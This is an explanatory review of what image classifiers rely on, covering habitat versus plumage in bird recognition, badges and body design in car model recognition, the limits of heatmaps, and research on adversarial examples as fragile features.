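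Birdwatchers use both plumage and surroundings. All About Birds' *Four Keys to Bird Identification* (2009) lists size and shape, colour pattern, behaviour and habitat. The Chipping Sparrow and the American Tree Sparrow both have a rusty cap, but the Chipping Sparrow has a black eye stripe with white above it, while the American Tree Sparrow has a brown eye stripe bordered with grey. The Great Crested Flycatcher and the Western Kingbird both have yellow bellies, but the flycatcher keeps to woods and their edges while the kingbird hunts in open country.

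In *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023) tested which cues classifiers use by giving a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called TransFG altered CUB photographs. In one version they replaced the background with black, and in another they cut out the bird and used a program to fill the gap with plausible scenery. They also retrained both networks with extra images of birds in unsuitable habitats, such as an albatross in a forest.

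| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, unsuitable habitats added | TransFG | TransFG, unsuitable habitats added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.8 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Black background | 76.1 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Bird removed | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Both networks rely mainly on the bird. Without it they are right about 6% of the time, well above the 0.5% expected from guessing but far too low to explain their normal accuracy. The drop on black backgrounds exaggerates the role of habitat, because the networks had never seen a bird on black. After the extra training, TransFG lost only 1.9 points on black backgrounds, and its accuracy on the original photographs was 0.3 points lower than before. That training also accustomed it to cut-out birds, so these figures do not measure habitat alone, but they suggest that habitat adds little on CUB.

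Nguyen and colleagues see habitat as a legitimate cue that classifiers should use more. Adding images of birds in suitable habitats raised accuracy by about 0.2 points on CUB and by up to 0.8 on NABirds, a larger collection with 555 classes. They also found that ResNet-50 was 8.5 points less accurate on NABirds photographs that show sky, which they treat as pictures of flying birds without habitat cues. On CUB the difference was only 0.9 points, and flying birds are also harder to recognise for other reasons, such as unusual poses.

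A network trained on broader classes can depend much more on a bird's surroundings. *Salient ImageNet* reports that, for the class "drake" (a male duck), adding noise to any cue that annotators had judged spurious reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to any cue that belongs to the duck reduced it by less than 5%. The contrast with CUB probably arises because a pond in the background distinguishes ducks from most of ImageNet's other classes, but not from the many other water birds in CUB.

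### When two attributes always occur together

We can know that a network relies on the bird in a photograph without knowing which of the bird's features it uses. Suppose that every bird in a dataset has both a yellow belly and a yellow breast, or neither. A network that uses the breast then gives the same answers as one that uses the belly, and no accuracy score on that dataset can distinguish them, however many photographs it contains. To tell them apart, researchers have to add birds with only one of the attributes, edit the photographs, or examine the inside of the network.

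In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes and then derive the species from them. In CUB, a blue forehead usually comes with a blue crown, and yellow underparts with a yellow belly. When the researchers edited the bill out of a photograph, the model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It predicted two of these attributes with high confidence even when the whole head was missing.

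Heidemann and colleagues propose comparing accuracy on photographs where two attributes are both present or both absent with accuracy on photographs where only one is present. On CUB, the gap was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs. The comparison is impossible for perfectly correlated attributes because no photographs show only one of them.

They then generated pictures of simple solids, in which they could control the correlation. In one set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with many flat faces) always appeared together. On new pictures without this correlation, the network detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. The network had apparently learned only the torus, because a network that reports an icosphere exactly when it detects a torus would score about 44% on the icosphere if each picture contains two to four different solids out of six,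 chosen at random.

When the correlation was 0.94, giving more weight to training pictures with only one of the two solids raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. This remedy also requires some pictures in which one attribute appears without the other.

The usual way of preparing CUB makes the problem worse. A single person annotated each photograph, so the labels contain many errors. To reduce these, researchers usually take a majority vote within each species and give all its photographs the same 112 attribute labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) that these shared labels match the annotations of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can score 100% on the shared labels by recognising the species and outputting its attributes, including those of the legs when the legs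 aren't visible.

Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that scores each attribute from a single 33-pixel square, which let them see what part of the image each score came from. With the shared labels, the square lay near the correct part in 80% of cases for head attributes but only 18% for body attributes. The model often scored attributes of the body, wings and tail from the head, which is very distinctive of the species. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs instead, these figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

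Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, broke the correlations with 38,400 generated images of birds, each with one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. One concept bottleneck model classified attributes correctly 95.9% of the time on ordinary CUB photographs. On the generated images, it detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time and still reported the old one in about 48% of cases. The best of the ten models detected the new attribute 45.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for people. Generated images may cause errors for other reasons, but a general loss of confidence would not explain why the model still reports the old attribute.

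These failures show that a network can correctly predict "yellow belly" without using the part of the image that shows the belly. Ordinary classifiers do not have to predict attributes, so the failures are not evidence that they ignore plumage.

### A practical criterion

Researchers disagree about what makes a cue spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four main grounds for calling a correlation spurious, with some papers using several: it fails on new data (44%), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it could cause harm (28%), or a person would not use it (18%). Habitat can be spurious on some of these grounds but not others. Birdwatchers use it, but it counts as irrelevant in the Waterbirds dataset, and whether it works on new photographs depends on where they were taken.

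The annotators of *Salient ImageNet* used a simpler rule and asked whether a cue was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. This rule excludes habitat but would accept the polka dots on a shower curtain. Two questions together work better:

1. Would the property still be there if someone photographed the same object somewhere else?
2. Does a description of the class that does not come from the dataset, such as a field guide, use the property to tell the class from similar ones?

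A cue is semantic if the answer to both questions is yes.

| Cue | Stays with the object | Tells the class from similar ones | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye stripe of a Chipping Sparrow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mesh of a window screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polka dots on a shower curtain | Yes | No | No |
| Woodland around a Great Crested Flycatcher | No | Yes | No |
| Feeder beside a hummingbird | No | No | No |

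A cue that fails this test does not necessarily need to be removed. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only if it can make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent, and they note that people also use context to become more certain. Woodland that makes a classifier slightly more confident about a flycatcher is less of a problem than a feeder that makes it predict "hummingbird" when no bird is present.

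The first question has no clear answer for rapeseed, because a photograph of a flowering field has no object separate from its surroundings. The second is hard to answer when members of a class differ. If only the males of a species have a certain pattern, the pattern is good evidence for the species, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. *Salient ImageNet* requires a core feature to always be part of the object, so its definition would exclude this pattern.

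Some birds have hardly any semantic cues that a photograph can show. eBird's *Acadian Flycatcher* says the species is "best distinguished from other flycatchers by habitat and voice", and Audubon's *Ask Kenn* likewise calls voice the most reliable clue for near-identical flycatchers. A photograph has no sound, and habitat fails the first question, which leaves faint marks such as a thin eye ring and long wingtips. A classifier that names this bird reliably may have learned to read those marks better than most birdwatchers, or it may be relying on the woods in the background.

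## Car make and model recognition as a test of semantic reliance

Cars are easier to study than flycatchers because most differences between car models are visible in a photograph. Researchers can also edit one feature of a car without changing the rest. This makes cars a good test of whether a classifier uses the cues that define its classes or others that merely correlate with them.

### Why cars suit the question

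A car's body is rigid, unlike that of a bird, which can fold its wings or turn its head. The headlights of a given model always sit in the same place relative to the grille and wheels, so a program can find the same part in thousands of photographs. A car's paint is weak evidence of its model, so repainting the car in a photograph should not change a good classifier's answer.

The parts that define a car's make and model also have names. *Democratizing Fine-grained Visual Recognition with Large Language Models* (2024) lists attributes for describing the cars in Stanford Cars, including the emblem, grille, headlights, taillights, roofline, door handles and side mirrors. It also lists body colour and wheel design, which can differ between two cars of the same model.

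Such descriptions contain much of the information a classifier needs. In *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chang and Chen (2025) built a system in which a vision-language model describes the car, the system looks up similar descriptions in a database, and a language model infers the make and model from them. This improved recognition by nearly 20% over a CLIP baseline. The result doesn't show that the body's design alone was enough to identify the car, because a description can also include any text on it.

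Most cars carry their maker's emblem, and many have the model's name in metal letters on the back. A photograph of a car therefore often contains the correct answer in writing, and a classifier that uses this text can score well even if it has learned little about visual features such as headlights.

### Stanford Cars, CompCars and Car-1000

Stanford Cars is the most widely used collection. It has 196 classes and, according to Ni and Huttunen's 2020 survey, *Vehicle Attribute Recognition by Appearance*, 16,185 photographs. Some classes differ only in the year of manufacture. *Learning Features and Parts for Fine-Grained Recognition* (Krause, Gebru and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the 2010 and 2012 Volkswagen New Beetles, which differ at the front bumper and the turn signal. The paper's method found parts automatically and compared their appearance. It reached 73.9% accuracy, compared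 with 69.3% when the same kind of features came from a fixed grid. Later networks have raised accuracy on Stanford Cars to around 95%.

CompCars is much larger. For *A Large-Scale Car Dataset for Fine-Grained Categorization and Verification*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) collected 136,727 photographs of whole cars and 27,618 close-ups of parts from car forums, other websites and search engines. These cover 1,716 models from 163 makers. A separate set of 44,481 photographs comes from surveillance cameras and shows cars only from the front.

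Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *Car-1000*, the newest of the three datasets, because Stanford Cars has no car models from 2013 or later. They chose 1,000 popular models from 166 makers, downloaded up to 500 pictures of each, and had three car experts filter the pictures. Of the 16 networks they trained, the best reached 89.5% accuracy, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 84.6%.

| Collection | Photographs | Classes in the accuracy test | Accuracy (%) |
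|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 16,185 | 196 | about 95 |
| CompCars, web photographs | 136,727 | 431 | 91.2 |
| CompCars, surveillance photographs | 44,481 | 281 | 98.4 |
| Car-1000 | 140,267 | 1,000 | 89.5 |

The CompCars figures date from 2015 and come from GoogLeNet, so a current network would probably do better on the web photographs.

None of these scores shows which cues the networks used. All three collections draw training and test photographs from the same sources. If a forum member posted ten pictures of one car in one driveway, a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set, and the driveway would become a useful cue. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates from Car-1000 by comparing a code computed from each file's contents. This catches only identical files, so resized or recompressed copies stay in.

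Image preparation removes some of the other possible shortcuts. On Stanford Cars, Krause and colleagues followed the standard procedure of cropping every training and test photograph to a box around the car. This removes most of the forecourt but leaves the ground under the car and whatever shows through its windows. In Car-1000, Hu and colleagues covered the number plates with uniform grey patches to protect the owners' privacy. This also removes a shortcut, because the plate in a press photograph sometimes shows the model's name.

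The 98.4% accuracy on surveillance photographs looks impressive given that some were taken at night or in fog. Yang and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the fixed viewpoint. Training a network on web photographs and testing it on surveillance photographs would better show what it has learned, since a cue tied to one source would not help. They tried this but show predictions for only eight cars and give no overall accuracy.

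### Naming a car from a single part

Car enthusiasts can often name a model from one part, and Yang and colleagues tested whether networks can do the same. They used close-ups of four exterior and four interior parts from 431 car models. For each part, they fine-tuned Overfeat, a network pretrained on ImageNet, on half of that part's close-ups and tested it on the other half.

| Part | Correct model (%) | Correct model among top five (%) |
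|---|---|---|
| Taillight | 68.4 | 85.9 |
| Steering wheel | 54.0 | 77.3 |
| Console | 53.5 | 74.5 |
| Dashboard | 50.2 | 73.6 |
| Air intake | 48.4 | 69.5 |
| Headlight | 47.9 | 69.0 |
| Fog light | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Gear lever | 35.5 | 58.9 |
| Vote of all eight networks | 80.8 | 92.7 |

Guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time, so every part is highly informative. The networks achieved this with very little data, since the 20,349 close-ups provide only about three training pictures for each part of each model.

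The pictures are so few that their origin matters a lot. If several close-ups of a model's steering wheel came from the same photo shoot, the network may have recognised the lighting or the upholstery rather than the wheel. Yang and colleagues do not report how many different cars they photographed or whether any car appears in both halves.

The taillight gave the best result in the table by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because taillights have more distinctive designs and the car model's name is often printed close by. If the printed name does help, the result depends partly on recognizing text.

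Their experiments with whole cars offer some indirect evidence about the role of lettering. A network trained and tested on front views was right 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.1% for one trained and tested on rear views. Lettering would explain why the rear does better in close-ups but worse here, since it is legible in a close-up but only a few pixels high in a picture of the whole car. If the advantage came from taillight design alone, rear views of whole cars might be expected to do better too. However, the rear-view network also had fewer training photographs, and for views from an angle the rear did better, at 59.8% to the front's 56.3%. Painting out the letters in the taillight close-ups would have tested the explanation directly, but Yang and colleagues did not try it.

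The experiment shows that many parts are sufficient for recognition, at least in close-up, but it does not test which of them a network uses when the image shows the whole car. Four of the eight parts are inside the car and barely visible in an ordinary photograph.

### How far a badge can take a classifier

An emblem identifies the maker, which is only part of the answer. Suppose a classifier always recognises the maker from the emblem and then guesses among that maker's models. With a maker that has k models in the collection, it is right once in k times. If every model has equally many photographs, each maker contributes k × 1/k = 1 model's worth of correct answers, so the overall accuracy is

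accuracy = number of makers / number of models

For Car-1000 this limit is 166/1,000, or about 17%, so emblems alone cannot explain an accuracy of 89%. A classifier that combined emblems with a rough idea of the body type could be much more accurate, because a maker may have only one or two pickups or sports cars. Lettering does not have this limit, since it can identify the exact model.

Older networks do not seem to have recognized emblems reliably. The emblem is on the front of almost every car, yet Yang and colleagues' front-view network named the right maker for only 71% of photographs. Their network trained on all views named the right model 76.7% of the time and the right maker 82.9% of the time. If both figures come from the same predictions, only about a quarter of the wrong models it named were from the right maker, although Yang and colleagues write that most were.

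Another of their experiments partly controls for the emblem. A network had to decide whether two photographs showed the same car model, and none of the models had appeared in its training data. GoogLeNet was right 85.2% of the time when the viewpoints were random. When the non-matching pairs always came from the same maker, so the emblem was no help in telling them apart, accuracy fell to 78.8%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. The emblem may explain part of this drop, but makers also give their models a similar look.

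The BMW-10 dataset would allow a stricter check. It contains 512 photographs of ten BMW sedans, according to Ni and Huttunen's survey. All ten sedans have the same blue-and-white emblem, so only the lettering would need to be removed.

### Is reading a badge a shortcut?

A car's badge is a semantic cue by the criterion applied above to birds and shower curtains. It stays on the car wherever the car is photographed, and buyers and sellers use it to tell models apart. It can even be the main difference between two classes. Opel and Vauxhall sell the same car as the Corsa, so if a dataset lists the two versions separately, a classifier has little else to distinguish them by.

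But a BMW 3 Series is still a 3 Series if its owner removes the badge or replaces it with a 5 Series badge. A classifier that depends on the lettering will fail in both cases, which is how a shortcut behaves. The bird criterion does not account for this because a bird's eye stripe cannot be removed or swapped like a badge.

Whether reliance on the badge matters depends on the use. *DeepLogo* (2015) describes an earlier system that deliberately used logo recognition as one of several signals for a car's make and model, and suggests using such a system to find mistakes in used-car advertisements. Reading the badge is useful there, because an advertisement for a Ford that shows a Volkswagen emblem is worth checking. Ni and Huttunen mention searching for stolen vehicles and number plates by checking whether the make of the car with a certain plate has changed since last month. A thief who swaps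 the badge along with the plate would defeat a system that only reads badges.

It seems best to treat the badge as a semantic cue and test it separately. A classifier's accuracy without badges is informative whatever we call them, and a single score on ordinary photographs does not show this accuracy.

### Car logos with an extra ring

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how vision-language models respond to altered versions of familiar logos. They changed the logos of Audi, Mercedes-Benz and Maserati, for example by giving Audi five rings instead of four, and placed each by hand on generated pictures of that maker's cars. Five body types, three colours and three image sizes per maker gave 135 images.

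The questions avoided the maker's name. For Audi, one was "How many overlapping circles are there in the logo of this car?" and the other asked for the same count in different words. Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) averaged 0.44% accuracy, equivalent to six correct answers out of 1,350. All five had answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures of the benchmark's familiar subjects.

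The models evidently answered from memory, which they could do only after recognising the make, but the experiment doesn't show how they recognised it. A model might have identified an Audi by its grille and then reported the number of rings an Audi should have, which would be reliance on the body. Or it might have taken the row of rings for the usual logo without counting them, which would be reliance on the badge. Telling these apart requires showing the model a car whose body and badge conflict, such as a BMW with an Audi logo, and asking for the make.

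Logo size was part of the difficulty, as accuracy was higher, at 17.6%, on altered shoe logos, which fill more of the picture. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge images, it did so for only about 11% of the logo questions, but it answered 69% of those correctly. The 69% figure covers both shoes and cars and is based on few questions. Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5 scored 15% on cars and shoes together, compared with 9% for o4-mini without tools.

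### Direct tests are rare

No published study appears to have measured how removing badges, repainting cars or swapping backgrounds affects the accuracy of a classifier trained to recognize car models.

In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025) studied brand cues in generated pictures, including pictures of cars. They wanted to stop image generators from producing trademarks and needed a way to check whether a picture still suggests a brand. They argue that a BMW remains easy to recognise without its logo because of its paired "kidney" grille. In one of their examples, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned the logo, the grille and the headlights before answering.

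The model may therefore be able to recognise a BMW without the badge, but that example does not show this because the logo was visible. The task is also much easier than telling car models apart. The model could choose from twelve brands, only three of which make cars, or answer that there was no brand, and its instructions were to consider design features as well as logos. It remains unknown whether a network could tell a 3 Series from a 5 Series without lettering.

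The closest comparison for the effect of backgrounds comes from dogs. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) tested CLIP on Stanford Dogs, a dog-breed dataset. CLIP named the breed correctly in 50.5% of full photographs, 58.0% when it saw only the dog and 5.1% when it saw only the background, so including the background slightly reduced accuracy. Cars could be different, because a dealer may photograph every example of a make in the same place. CLIP was also not trained on Stanford Dogs, so it could not have learned which backgrounds go with which breeds in that dataset.

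### A test that could separate the explanations

A car classifier might rely mainly on surface texture, the badge (including any lettering), the background, or the design of the body. Editing the feature it relies on should greatly reduce its accuracy, while editing the others should change it little.

Existing tools can cover logos and change backgrounds. *SLANT* (2024), which treats logos as spurious cues, finds them with a ready-made detector and covers them with a black mask. For cars, matching paint would be a better fill, since a black rectangle on a bonnet is itself unusual. *Noise or Signal* (2020) separates objects from backgrounds without hand-drawn outlines and recombines them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does this with a detector that finds the object and a generator that fills in the scene behind it.

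Every edit leaves traces, and a network may stumble over these rather than over the missing cue. Each test edit therefore needs a control edit that alters the picture in the same way but keeps the cue:

| Test edit | Control edit | Account that predicts a large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove emblem and lettering | Remove patches of plain bodywork of the same size and refill them | Badge |
| Replace the pattern inside the grille with another model's, keeping the outline | Replace it with the pattern from another photograph of the same model | Texture |
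| Put the car on a background from another model's photographs | Put it on a different background from its own model's photographs | Background |
| Replace the lights, bumper and grille outline with another model's | Replace them with those of another car of the same model | Body design |
| Repaint the car in a new colour | Repaint it in its original colour | None of the four |

The loss due to a cue is

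loss = accuracy after the control edit − accuracy after the test edit

Suppose two networks each classify 90% of 1,000 unedited photographs correctly. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the results would be read.

| Cue changed (invented numbers) | Network A: control → test (%) | Loss | Network B: control → test (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emblem and lettering | 89 → 86 | 3 | 89 → 55 | 34 |
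| Grille pattern | 87 → 81 | 6 | 88 → 85 | 3 |
| Background | 88 → 86 | 2 | 87 → 70 | 17 |
| Lights, bumper, grille outline | 86 → 35 | 51 | 86 → 69 | 17 |
| Paint | 89 → 88 | 1 | 89 → 88 | 1 |

Network A depends mainly on the design of the body, as intended. Network B has the same ordinary accuracy but depends heavily on badges and also uses the background. Without the controls, A's loss from replaced parts would appear to be 55 points instead of 51, because editing alone lowers its accuracy by four points. With 1,000 photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so losses of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

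The pattern of the grille is part of what defines a car model, so a large loss in the second row would not mean that the network takes a shortcut. In the fourth row, a 3 Series with the face of a 5 Series has no clearly correct label, so it makes sense to count how often the network's answer changes to the car model that supplied the parts.

A small loss after removing one cue needs a follow-up, because a network might recognise a car by its badge or its headlights, whichever is available. Removing only one would then do little harm. If network A lost 3 points without the badge, 5 without the headlights and 40 without both, it would be using either cue when the other was missing. Some photographs should therefore receive two edits at once.

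The same tools can measure whether a classifier relies more on the badge or the body. Putting 5 Series lettering on the back of a 3 Series makes the two cues conflict, and we can then compare the share of answers that match each. This is a fairer test than a cat with elephant skin, since cars with the wrong badge exist.

The test photographs should come from a source that supplied none of the training pictures. Rear views should be scored separately, because usually only they show the model's name. It would also help to retrain each network with some edited pictures and repeat the test. If the edits then no longer reduce accuracy, and accuracy on unedited pictures has not fallen, the network was able to use other cues all along, but its original training had not required them.

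### Why heatmaps cannot settle it

A quicker method is to draw a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to the network's answer. If the headlights are highlighted, the network may have used them, but the heatmap does not prove it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this inference with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the training data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In a second version, it appeared on half of each and was useless. A third version had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and then applied five common heatmap methods.

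The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Given a random dog and a random cat, they ranked the two correctly 92% of the time when watermarks were still more common on dogs, but only 79% of the time when watermarks were equally common on both. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89% in both cases.

The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whether or not the watermark had been informative in training. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been informative explained at most 3%. Heatmaps for networks trained without watermarks highlighted the watermark even more. A simple edge-detection filter, without any network, produced similar maps.

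Importance was slightly but consistently higher when the watermark had been informative, so heatmaps partly reflect what a network has learned. But the difference is far too small to see in a single heatmap, and people usually look at them one at a time. The experiments cover only small convolutional networks and five methods, and others may do better.

Heatmaps are especially poor evidence of what a network relies on when it classifies cars. Emblems, chrome grilles and headlights are bright and have sharp edges, so they would probably light up in a heatmap even if the network ignored them. Researchers established that a horse classifier relied on a source tag by pasting the tag onto an image of a Ferrari. The case is sometimes cited as a success for heatmaps, but the heatmap only drew attention to the tag.

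Even an accurate heatmap would show only the location of the features a classifier relied on. On many cars the emblem sits in the middle of the grille, so a bright spot there could mean the classifier used the emblem, the pattern of the slats or the outline of the opening. A bright spot at a taillight could come from the lamp or the letters beside it.

A network may also attend to the right place and still use it incorrectly. Vo and colleagues mapped the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller vision-language model, while it counted the rings on an altered Audi logo. In the last layer, its attention covered all five rings, but its answer was four.

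## How reliance on fragile features could cause adversarial examples

It isn't obvious why the cues a classifier uses should affect its resistance to adversarial attacks. Swapping a car's headlights or painting over its badge is a large, visible change, whereas an adversarial attack leaves both looking the same.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that attacks on convolutional networks succeed partly because the networks rely on texture. Borji counts shape, edges and corners as robust features and texture as a non-robust one. The networks lean towards texture because far more pixels lie on surfaces than on outlines. To support the argument, Borji points out that an edge detector finds almost the same edges before and after a weak attack. But the attacked network's own response to those edges may still change a great deal.

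### A faint pattern and a bold one

A small calculation shows which conditions the argument depends on. Each image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness is measured as a deviation from mid-grey, with no limit at black or white. A pattern assigns each pixel a sign, plus where it brightens the pixel and minus where it darkens it. Images of the first class contain the pattern, and images of the second contain its negative. The classifier multiplies each pixel's value by its sign in the pattern, adds up the results, and chooses the first class if the total is positive.

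If the pattern is faint, with an amplitude of 0.01, an image of the first class scores 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If it is bold, with an amplitude of 0.5, the image scores 5,000. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push every pixel against its sign by about 0.031, which lowers the score by

10,000 × 8/255 ≈ 314

The faint pattern's score drops from 100 to −214, and the answer flips. The bold pattern's score drops to 4,686, and the answer stands.

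The arrangement of the signs does not affect this result. Thin stripes repeated across the image form a texture, and a single bright block on a dark background forms a shape, but the sums are the same, so the attack defeats a faint shape but not a bold texture.

A pattern this faint can still be highly predictive. Suppose each pixel also varies at random by about 0.1, ten times the pattern's amplitude. These variations mostly cancel, so over 10,000 pixels they typically add up to only 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, while the pattern adds up to 100. The classifier is therefore almost never wrong, even though nobody could see the pattern it uses. Random noise is a poor attack for the same reason. Moving every pixel up or down by 8/255 at random changes the score by about 3, compared with 314 when every change pushes the score in the same direction.

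Suppose every image contains both patterns and their signs agree on exactly half of the pixels, so neither adds to the other's score. The attacker can shift the score by 8/255 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| What the classifier uses | Score | Largest shift at 8/255 | Score after attack | Smallest change per pixel that flips the answer (steps of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern only | 100 | 314 | −214 | 2.6 |
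| Bold pattern only | 5,000 | 314 | 4,686 | 128 |
| Both, equal weights | 5,100 | 314 | 4,786 | 130 |
| Both, faint one weighted 100 times as heavily | 15,000 | 31,373 | −16,373 | 3.8 |
| Bold pattern, plus a meaningless one weighted 100 times as heavily | 5,000 | 31,373 | −26,373 | 1.3 |

With equal weights, the classifier uses the faint pattern but is still robust. It becomes fragile at this budget once the faint pattern has more than about 23 times the weight of the bold one. Training could easily push the ratio that high, because if the bold pattern is misleading in some of the training images, the classifier can get those images right only by weighting the faint pattern more than 50 times as heavily, which improves its accuracy at the expense of its robustness.

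The last row of the table has a different cause. No ordinary image contains the meaningless pattern, so it adds only random variation of about 1,000, too little to overturn a score of 5,000. Test accuracy hardly drops, so the problem doesn't show up in the test scores. But an attacker can add the pattern to an image and change the answer.

All five classifiers are linear, so many small changes to the input add up in each of them, which is the effect Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014 to explain adversarial examples. But two of the five withstand the attack, so this effect alone is not enough to make a classifier fragile. The classifier also has to put a lot of weight on faint features. The dispute since 2019 has largely been about whether those features are real clues to the class or quirks of the network.

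### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it is a real clue. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

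It is robustly useful if the correlation holds even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every image:

average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The faint pattern is an example, apart from the scaling, because its average falls from 100 to −214. The bold pattern is robustly useful.

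Neither condition depends on whether the feature is texture or shape, or on whether it relates to what defines the class. A network's measurement of a BMW's headlights could be non-robust, while its measurement of the paving under the car could be robust. "Non-robust" therefore means something different from "texture" and "spurious", though writers often conflate the three.

Ordinary training favours useful features, whether or not they are robust. In a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of data points, Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. If the points in each cloud hardly vary in some direction, even a small difference in that direction is strong evidence of the class, and an attacker can create that difference with only a small change to the input.

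### Training on mislabelled images

Their best-known experiment tests whether real photographs contain such features. It has three steps:

1. Take a training image, say of a cat, and pick a target class, say "dog". Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network calls it a dog.
2. Label the altered image "dog", although it still looks like a cat. Do this for the whole training set.
3. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

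To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. In one version, the researchers chose each image's target class at random, so the visible content was unrelated to the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule that assigned all images of a given class to the same other class. This made the visible content misleading, because a network that learned from it would label real cats as dogs and score close to zero.

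| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes, such as dog and bird. Random guessing would be about 10% accurate on either benchmark. The new networks can only have learned about real dogs from the invisible alterations, so those alterations must contain something also found in real photographs of dogs.

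With random targets, part of the accuracy may come from faint traces of visible features that the alteration leaves in the image. The fixed rule guards against this because the visible features then point to the wrong class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. The effect is real, but its size under the fixed rule depends a good deal on the experimental details.

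Ilyas and colleagues use the result to explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same fragile features from the data, reversing those features should mislead both. The team trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the usefulness of such noise-like features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This is a stricter test than the original experiment, which required only that the features help with the task at hand.

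The formal definition is also too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* mixes a robust feature with a non-robust one and points out that the mixture can count as useful and non-robust without being a fundamental feature of the data. The classifier in the last row of the table above is such a mixture. Its score correlates with the class and an attack reverses it, yet the data contain no faint clue. Ilyas and colleagues accept this criticism of their definition but reply that their experiment is a stricter test. They argue that a network trained on images altered with a meaningless pattern would not learn anything about real photographs, and theirs did.

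### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make adversarial examples that do not rely on fragile features of the data. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10, along with ten others of the same design that started from different random weights. He then searched for alterations that made the target network give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. The ten should also have learned any fragile feature that is really in the data, so requiring them to answer correctly discourages alterations that use such features.

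At a budget of 8/255, these alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD attacks (99.6%). But they gave a freshly trained network the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment, using the fixed rule:

| Images used for training | Accuracy on correct labels (%) | Accuracy on shifted labels (%) |
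|---|---|---|
| Altered with PGD | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Altered with Nakkiran's method | 2.5 | 75.9 |

"Shifted labels" are the labels a network would give if it had learned only from the visible content. With Nakkiran's alterations, the network learned almost entirely from that content.

Nakkiran's second demonstration uses images with no texture or shape. Each is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Brightness separates the classes so clearly that a simple linear rule withstands very large changes to the images. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Nakkiran attributes the fragility to the wrong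 labels, which the network could fit only by making its output change very steeply.

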